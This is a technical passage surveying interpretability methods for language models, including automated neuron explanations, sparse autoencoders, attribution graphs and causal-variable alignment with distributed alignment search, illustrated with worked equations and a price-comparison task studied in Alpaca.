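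A probe can read any direction, so it works even when neurons are mixed, but it finds only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. Nobody has a list of what a chat model represents. Researchers therefore wanted to look for patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) automated the naming by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and the researchers record how strongly each neuron responds to every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the strongest responses, with the activation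 listed beside each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then simulates the neuron, predicting its activations on new excerpts from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Most explanations scored badly. In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and calls most of them "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues got an average score of 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate the neurons. They found that simpler ways of presenting the excerpts helped when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations but made no significant difference with GPT-4, so the prompt was probably not the main problem.

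Even a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences written for the purpose. On average, a neuron responded to only 64 percent of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only half of the phrases it responded to fitted the explanation. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, did not respond to one occurrence of "Thursday" but did respond in a sentence about Philadelphia.

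This can happen because the scoring method uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of detecting the mistake is $1-0.999^5$, or about half a percent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that the problem gets worse for rarer and more specific features.

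OpenAI also acknowledged that the explanations describe what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences. Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether neurons had the causal roles their explanations implied, with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" for neurons that supposedly represent years. They found no evidence of these roles.

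### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that are directions spread over many neurons. If features take this form, better explanations of individual neurons will not recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations without changing the model. It builds on methods that neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to study vision.

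An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $f_i$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$:

$$f(h)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, the offsets and the directions to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

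$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)$$

The directions have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

For example, three features in a two-dimensional space could have the directions $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU. For the activation $(2,\,0)$, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. With $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is 0.2. The sum $3d_1+d_2+d_3$ gives the same activation, but its penalty is 0.5, so training favors the description with one feature. The method depends on few features being active at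 once, because if the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5,\,0.87)$, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each, and half of the activation is missing from the reconstruction.

The penalty also distorts the result slightly. In the first case, the loss is lowest when $f_1$ is 1.95 rather than 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Several later versions of the autoencoder change the activation function or the penalty to reduce this effect.

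Researchers call the entries $f_i$ features, but they still need to show that these match the properties the model represents. After training, someone reads the texts on which an entry is most active and names it. An autoencoder trained on Alpaca might produce a feature for sums of money and another for yes-or-no questions. The loss does not require a feature that is active exactly when a price exceeds its lower bound, even if Alpaca computes this.

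### The two papers of autumn 2023

Two groups showed within weeks of each other that this works on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU. They scored the features with OpenAI's procedure, without human ratings. In early layers, the features scored much higher than neurons, random directions and two standard ways of decomposing data, but in the last layer they scored barely higher. The absolute scores were modest. The first five features in one layer, listed without selection, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

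They also used the features for patching, on the indirect-object task. Instead of replacing a whole activation, they changed only a chosen set $F$ of features to their values on the source input:

$$\tilde h=h+\sum_{i\in F}\big(f_i(h_{\text{source}})-f_i(h)\big)\,d_i$$

Shifting the model's predictions by a given amount took fewer of these features than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But the reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, making the model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

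Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a much smaller model more thoroughly. It had one layer with 512 neurons, and they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations. Most of the analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features. One author, who did not know which items were features and which were neurons, rated how well a single explanation fitted each item's weak and strong responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is the best human evidence from 2023, although it comes from one rater and 162 features and neurons.

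One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active, so the label "Arabic script" fits the high values much better than the low ones. No single neuron closely matched the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text.

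As a control, Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a model with shuffled weights. It found many features for single tokens, but few other features they could interpret. The trained model's features therefore reflect what the model learned as well as regularities in the text.

Replacing the MLP layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss 21 percent as much as deleting the layer did. It would be better to test the written explanations by replacing each activation with the value its explanation predicts. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a naive version of this test, for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

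### Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody knew whether the method would work beyond such models, on one that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, an instruction-tuned model that Anthropic then offered to customers. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

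Many of the features are abstract. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to insecure code, deception or sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues caution that a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies, since it may only show that the model represents the concept of lying. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the bridge feature held at a high value, which kept bringing up the bridge.

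The larger autoencoders wasted much of their capacity on "dead" features, which were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 percent of the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest, which had about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Outsiders could not repeat the work because Claude's weights are closed and Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

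### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes one point in the network but does not show how one set of features produces the next. This is hard to trace through an MLP layer because the layer is nonlinear, so the effect of one input feature depends on all the others. A transcoder gets around this problem by using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input, so a researcher can substitute the transcoder for the layer.

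Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $m^{\ell}$ for the real output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

$$f^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat m^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}f^{k}$$

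JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training again minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those for Haiku had up to 30 million features.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest predictions. That isn't close enough to explain any particular answer. So for each prompt, they build a local replacement model, which adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and position and freezes the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. The correction guarantees that its output matches the original exactly,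 so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The attribution graph comes from this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. With so much frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by a fixed weight:

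$$A_{s\to t}=f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to it, and the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and keeps about 80 percent of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so people group similar features by hand and label the groups.

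Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model outputs "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and these lead to features for outputting "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because the attention weights are frozen. Such graphs show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. This could be a serious gap for the price task, where an explanation has to cover how the model retrieves the right bound.

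The errors have no incoming edges, so the graphs don't explain whatever passes through them. The replacement model may also compute the answer differently from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original. The effects mostly matched the graphs qualitatively.

A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison points out in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. According to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on such research, the paper reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. They are harder to read when a feature prevents an output. The published cases are therefore among the successes, and a researcher who needs to explain one particular answer will usually not get a satisfying explanation.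 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs on open-weight models, so other groups can find out how often the method succeeds on them.

### Features that split, vanish or change

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that the features depend on how many the autoencoder is allowed. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. This splitting did not much concern them, since a small dictionary of features may summarise what a large one gives in detail. But it means there is no natural number of features. Cunningham and colleagues also found no point at which extra sparsity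 suddenly made the autoencoder's reconstructions much worse, which they took as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

Absorption is a worse problem because it makes a good label misleading. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 whenever "short" appears. Using a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors an autoencoder whose "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) documented this effect. Someone monitoring such a feature would see it activate correctly on many words and have no warning of the exceptions.

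Features also differ between training runs. Bricken and colleagues had found close matches for their chosen features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, in a second network trained from different random starting values. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random starting values, and found that about 30 percent of the features were shared. The prominent features may well be stable while most of the dictionary is not. Barez and colleagues list duplicated, dead, split, absorbed and unstable features among the method's known failures.

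### Weak results against probes, and the replies

The results most damaging to sparse autoencoders came from practical tests. If an autoencoder recovers the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on its features should do well, especially when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the raw activations. The *AxBench* comparison had found similar results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did too when it tried to detect harmful requests, and said in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

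Peng, Movva and colleagues replied later in 2025 that these tests evaluated the method on the wrong task. A probe is trained on labels for a known concept, so it should be better at detecting that concept, while an autoencoder can find concepts that nobody had thought to label. This is a fair defence of the method's original purpose, but it narrows the claim, because a researcher who finds a promising feature this way may do better to collect labels and train a probe for it.

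Other researchers have tried to improve how autoencoders are trained. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoders have small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and training them this way means general features must work without the specific ones that might absorb them. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes another change. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose argued in 2025 for using transcoders instead, because they found transcoder features easier to interpret.

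The method is nonetheless widely used in 2026. Zhang and colleagues treat its features as a standard object of study alongside heads and neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites applications in filtering training data, removing knowledge, strengthening refusals and building search systems. Its subtitle separates recoverability, interpretability and utility. This division is sensible because a feature can be easy to name and useful for steering even if the model doesn't rely on it.

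Researchers have partly returned to studying neurons. Ameisen and colleagues noted that attribution graphs built from MLP neurons can still be informative. In November 2026 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that written descriptions of single neurons could predict when they fire with 95 percent accuracy. One of these neurons responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the subject is inequality. The accuracy figure depends on how often the neurons fire in the test text, since always predicting that a neuron stays silent would score well if it rarely fires. Still, the descriptions are much more specific than those GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2, and they weaken the assumption that researchers must replace neurons with something else before they can interpret a model.

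## Causal-variable alignment: testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm

In causal-variable alignment, a researcher writes down an algorithm that would solve the task, looks for a part of the network that corresponds to each of the algorithm's variables, and tests the match by swapping activations between inputs. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to the AI safety term.) *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) set out this procedure and suggested taking candidate algorithms from linguistics and cognitive science. With circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, researchers instead begin by finding heads or features that matter, then try to work out what these do.

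### What the algorithm predicts

The program that compares the price with each bound has two intermediate variables. L is true if the price is at or above the lower bound, R is true if the price is at or below the upper bound, and the answer is "Yes" if both are true. Before touching the network, a researcher can work out what this program would do if L took its value from another input:

| | Bounds | Price | L | R | Answer |
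|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.50 | false | true | No |
| Source input | 3.00 to 7.00 | 8.00 | true | false | No |
| Base input with L from the source | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.50 | true | true | Yes |

The answer is "No" for both inputs, but replacing the base's value of L with the source's changes it to "Yes". If the network's output also changes to "Yes" after the matching activation swap, the swap can't simply have copied the source's answer, which was "No".

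The midpoint program makes a different prediction for the same pair. The midpoints are 4.00 and 5.00, the prices are 2.50 and 3.00 away from their respective midpoints, and half the gap is 2.00 in both cases. Replacing any one of these values in the base with its value from the source leaves the answer at "No".

Many pairs are less useful. If the source price were also too low, L would be false in both inputs, so the program would predict no change. Geiger and colleagues (2021) called a pair "impactful" only if the swap should change the answer.

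### Causal models and abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the formal definitions. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The price program $\mathcal{A}$ has three input variables and these mechanisms:

$$L=[\text{price}\ge\text{low}],\qquad R=[\text{price}\le\text{high}],\qquad Y=L\wedge R$$

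A neural network $\mathcal{N}$ is a causal model too. Its variables are the numbers it computes, and its weights determine the mechanisms.

An intervention fixes a variable $X$ at a value $x$ by replacing the mechanism of $X$ with a constant, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The output of a model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $b$ under this intervention is written $\mathcal{M}_{X\leftarrow x}(b)$. For the base input above, $\mathcal{A}_{L\leftarrow\text{true}}(b)$ is "Yes".

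An alignment gives each variable $X$ of the algorithm a set $\Pi_X$ of network variables and a function $\pi_X$ that translates their values into a value of $X$. The sets can't overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variable that belongs to none of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in a small network built by hand to compare pairs of inputs. Two of its neurons compute

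$$H_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad H_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

Both neurons are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The variable "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" therefore corresponds to the set $\{H_1,H_2\}$, and $\pi$ returns "true" when the two neurons have the same value. One neuron would not be enough, because $H_1$ is also zero when $x_1$ is smaller.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under a given alignment if this holds for every input and every intervention $i$ on the network that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm:

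$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}$$

Each side stands for the values of all the variables after the intervention, and $\tau$ applies all the translations $\pi_X$ at once. The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. This is much stricter than requiring the same answers to the same questions, which both price programs give.

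The definition also addresses an older philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early answers required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions matched. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that many philosophers came to see this requirement as too easy to satisfy because of a series of "triviality arguments". Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold under interventions, though philosophers and machine-learning researchers still have to decide which mappings to allow.

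### Interchange intervention accuracy

To set L to "true" inside a network, a researcher needs to know which activations mean "true". An interchange intervention avoids the problem by using an activation from a real input. If L is true for the source input, then the activation that the network computes there stands for "true", provided the alignment is right. For a source input $s$ and a base input $b$, the intervention gives

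$$\mathcal{M}_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)$$

where $X(s)$ is the value that $X$ has on the source. On a network, this is ordinary activation patching. The difference is that the researcher performs the same operation on the algorithm, which predicts what the patch should do.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of correct predictions over a set $D$ of pairs:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow\Pi_X(s)}(b)\big)=\mathcal{A}_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Big]$$

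This comparison uses only the outputs, so $\tau$ here just translates the network's output into "Yes" or "No". If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The measure comes from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which instead used swaps to train a network's weights until it behaved like a chosen algorithm.

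A perfect score is rare in practice. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related, such as whether the first entails the second, on a dataset whose labels come from a tree-shaped algorithm. BERT reached 88 percent accuracy, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 percent. For each intermediate variable in the tree, such as the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the researchers tested swaps at many layers and token positions, using a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples. No position gave the predicted result for every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap did. These groups were much larger in BERT than in the LSTM.

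They also trained probes at the same positions. The probes detected the relation between the object phrases almost everywhere, even after a correction for what they could memorise, whereas swaps worked at only a few positions. This is good evidence that much of what a probe can detect at a position doesn't affect the answer from that position.

### A variable that no neuron holds

The 2021 method has two weaknesses. It finds alignments by trying them one at a time, and it assumes that each variable has its own separate set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how the second assumption can fail in a network with only two neurons. Suppose the network receives L and R as ones and zeros and has to say whether both are true. It computes

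$$h_1=0.94L-0.34R,\qquad h_2=0.34L+0.94R$$

and answers "Yes" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This is right for all four inputs, since the sum reaches 1.88 when both are true and at most 1.28 otherwise. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the network turns the point $(L,R)$ through 20 degrees before adding its coordinates.

A base input with $L=0$ and $R=1$ gives the activation $(-0.34,\,0.94)$, and a source input with both equal to 1 gives $(0.60,\,1.28)$. Replacing the base's value of L with the source's should change the answer to "Yes". Copying only the first neuron from the source gives $(0.60,\,0.94)$, whose sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "No". Copying only the second gives a sum of 0.94, and the answer is still "No".

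The swap works if the researcher first turns both activations back by 20 degrees:

$$z=Qh,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.94&0.34\\-0.34&0.94\end{pmatrix}$$

The base becomes $(0,1)$ and the source becomes $(1,1)$. Copying the first coordinate from the source turns the base into $(1,1)$, and rotating back gives $(0.60,\,1.28)$. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "Yes". The network represents L as a direction that runs through both neurons.

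A single swap could have missed the mistake. With a source of $L=1$ and $R=0$, copying the first neuron gives $(0.94,\,0.94)$ and the predicted "Yes". This wrong alignment matches the prediction for 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an IIA of 0.94, while the rotated one matches all 16. An IIA of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks here because the prediction is "No" for 12 of the pairs, so a network that always output "No" would score 0.75. Geiger and colleagues balanced the two answers in their experimental data, so a constant answer scores 0.5.

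### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, and with thousands of dimensions there are far too many rotations to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and token position, where the activation has $n$ numbers, and decides how many dimensions $k$ to give the variable. Training then repeats these steps:

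1. Pick a base input and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would answer if the variable took its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs, record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$, and multiply each by the rotation matrix $Q$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network from there.
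5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust $Q$ to make that answer more probable.

If $q_1,\dots,q_k$ are the first $k$ rows of $Q$, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\tilde h_b=h_b+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(q_j^\top(h_s-h_b)\big)\,q_j$$

The swap changes only the activation's component in the chosen subspace and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged. When $k=n$, this is ordinary patching of the whole activation. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and the researcher can swap one block or take different blocks from different source inputs.

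Training adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed, so it can find a subspace where swaps already have the right effect but can't teach the network the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* used the same kind of loss to train the weights.

This makes the search practical. For a layer of 32 neurons, Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 16 would take about 19 years, while DAS took a little over eight minutes. Learning the full matrix still takes a lot of computation when activations are large. At one position in Alpaca, the matrix would have nearly 17 million entries, and a matrix rotating all the positions in a BERT input together would have 15.4 billion. Since only the first $k$ rows affect the swap, Geiger and colleagues suggested learning just those.

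In this first version, the researcher also has to try different values of $k$ by hand. Wu and colleagues removed this step when they applied the method to Alpaca. A rotation can isolate a variable only if the network represents it in a flat subspace. For variables on curved surfaces, Geiger and colleagues suggested an invertible nonlinear function as the alignment map, but left that to later work. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS more broadly, allowing any learnable invertible function.

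### Two equalities

The first test used a task from research on reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects are equal within both pairs or within neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on this task until it made no mistakes on new objects.

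The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm with a variable only for the first pair's equality, and one whose only variable is the identity of the first object, so that all the comparisons happen in the final step. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA in any layer for DAS and for two methods that align variables with whole neurons: one searches over groups of adjacent neurons, and the other uses the neuron alignment closest to the rotation DAS learned.

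| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Groups of adjacent neurons | Closest neuron alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Equality of the first pair | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The first two rows don't conflict, because a network that checks both pairs also checks the first. The third row shows that DAS can fail to find a match for an algorithm even if that algorithm gives the right answers. The match was also limited to the first layer. The best score for the two equalities fell from 1.00 there to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, presumably because the network had begun to combine them by then.

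The neuron search was a fairly weak baseline. It covered only groups of neighbouring neurons, and the neurons closest to the DAS solution scored higher on the two equalities (0.73 against 0.60). A full search might have scored higher still, though DAS's 1.00 would be hard to beat. These scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which uses DAS to look for number variables, more safely reports scores on pairs held out from training.

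Geiger and colleagues then checked whether DAS could find an algorithm where there was none. They applied it to untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that a rotation can exploit. They present the experiment as evidence that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The experiment supports that claim for the small networks tested, but much less for a language model with thousands of dimensions at every position.

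### One entailment, or two words

The second test used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in a single word, which is more general in one of them. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "People are not playing sitars" does not entail "People are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

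At layer 9, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment (an IIA of 1.00) in the activation at BERT's classification token. Each variable took up 256 of the 768 dimensions. The best alignment with whole neurons scored 0.51, about chance.

They then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to find the identity of a single word within the entailment subspace, reaching an IIA of 0.98. The subspace that seemed to represent "taxi entails car" therefore held "taxi" and "car" separately. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the algorithm predicted every swap correctly even though BERT may not yet have worked out the relation at that layer. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, which suggests that the network represents whether two objects are equal without keeping the objects themselves.

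A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not show how a network encodes a variable. Comparing rival algorithms directly also helps, because an algorithm whose only variable was a word's identity scored up to 0.96 on BERT. IIA alone would barely have distinguished it from the algorithm with entailment and negation.

### Scores between chance and one

An IIA of 0.8 might mean that the algorithm is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases by returning to the 2021 idea of grouping inputs that can exchange values. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers, then look for a group in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked.

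In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was trained to compute $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$, where each $o$ is a simple true-or-false comparison. The first algorithm tested deliberately had no intermediate variables, only the final answer. At one position in layer 7, distributed alignment search (DAS) aligned the answer with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs then split into two groups, according to whether $o_1\wedge o_2$ was true. When it is false, the answer equals $o_3$, so a subspace that tracks only $o_3$ appears to hold the answer.

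From this, Li and colleagues learned which variable was missing. They added $o_1\wedge o_2$ to the algorithm, repeated the analysis, and recovered the remaining structure step by step. The approach eases one of the main limitations of causal-variable alignment, that someone has to think of the right algorithm before testing it. However, the example is favourable because the researchers chose the formula and knew what to look for.

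### Other methods in the same terms

*Causal Abstraction* describes most of the other methods in this field as tests of simpler causal models. When a researcher patches a whole activation, the causal model is a chain from the input through one variable to the output. If the patch fully reproduces the source input's answer, everything that differs between the two inputs and affects the answer passes through that activation. The chain doesn't specify what the middle variable computes, so a successful patch can't distinguish between the two price programs.

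Erasure and circuit analysis each correspond to a causal model whose middle variable records only whether the researcher has intervened. In erasure, the variable is whether the researcher has removed a concept, and the model predicts worse performance if so. This can show that a network uses the concept, but the model doesn't represent the concept's values or how they determine the answer. In circuit analysis, the variable is whether the researcher has cut all the connections outside the circuit, and the model predicts that the behaviour will persist if so. This model doesn't include the roles that Kevin Wang and colleagues gave to the heads in GPT-2 Small, such as name movers. Their evidence for these roles comes from separate experiments on individual heads.

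Causal scrubbing seems closer to an interchange intervention, since it also tests a written hypothesis, but it swaps a variable's activation only for one with the same value. It therefore doesn't test what happens when the value changes. An interchange intervention on L does test this. The hypothesis implies that two "No" inputs should produce a "Yes", which is easier to get wrong than a prediction that nothing will change.

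A linear probe supplies an alignment map. The directions it reads become the first coordinates of a rotation, and the remaining directions fill the others. Researchers can test this map with swaps, as with DAS, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the alignment is correct. *Causal Abstraction* treats a sparse autoencoder as only an approximate alignment map because the autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly. Someone also still has to match its features with the variables of an algorithm.

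Steering fits this framework least well. Researchers can include it by defining what each added vector corresponds to in the algorithm, but the resulting account may describe only how to control the network. For example, a steering vector can push activations along a direction in which they have the same value for every real input. Adding the vector may change the output a great deal, even though swapping the values along that direction between two inputs would change nothing.

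## The Alpaca study: finding two yes-or-no variables in a 7-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, researchers had used causal-variable alignment only on fairly small networks trained for a single task, such as a BERT model trained to judge entailment. Wu and colleagues wanted to try it on Alpaca, which nobody had trained to compare prices. They started with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation so that swapping part of an activation between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the value of a variable. One step of DAS still relied on trial and error, which they had to eliminate to make the method practical for a model this large.

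### Learning the size of the subspace

In the original DAS, the researcher must choose in advance how many of the rotated coordinates belong to each variable. If there are too few, the swap transfers only part of the variable, and if there are too many, it also transfers other information from the source input, which can change the answer when the algorithm predicts no change. An activation in Alpaca has 4,096 coordinates, and one training run in the study took about an hour and a half. At that rate, trying every possible size at a single layer and token position would take one processor more than eight months. Trying only a few sizes would be faster but might miss the one that works.

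The size is a whole number, and gradient descent can only adjust quantities that change smoothly. Boundless DAS, the new version of the method, therefore gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. After the rotation, the coordinates form a row, and each variable $j$ gets the stretch between two movable boundaries, $c_j$ and $c_{j+1}$. The weight at coordinate $i$ is

$$(M_j)_i=\sigma\Big(\frac{i-c_j}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{c_{j+1}-i}{\beta}\Big)$$

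where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression. The product is close to 1 well inside the stretch and close to 0 well outside it. The number $\beta$, called the temperature, controls how gradual the change is at the edges.

Suppose a variable's boundaries are at 0 and 300. At a temperature of 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 has a weight of 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 1 and 0.

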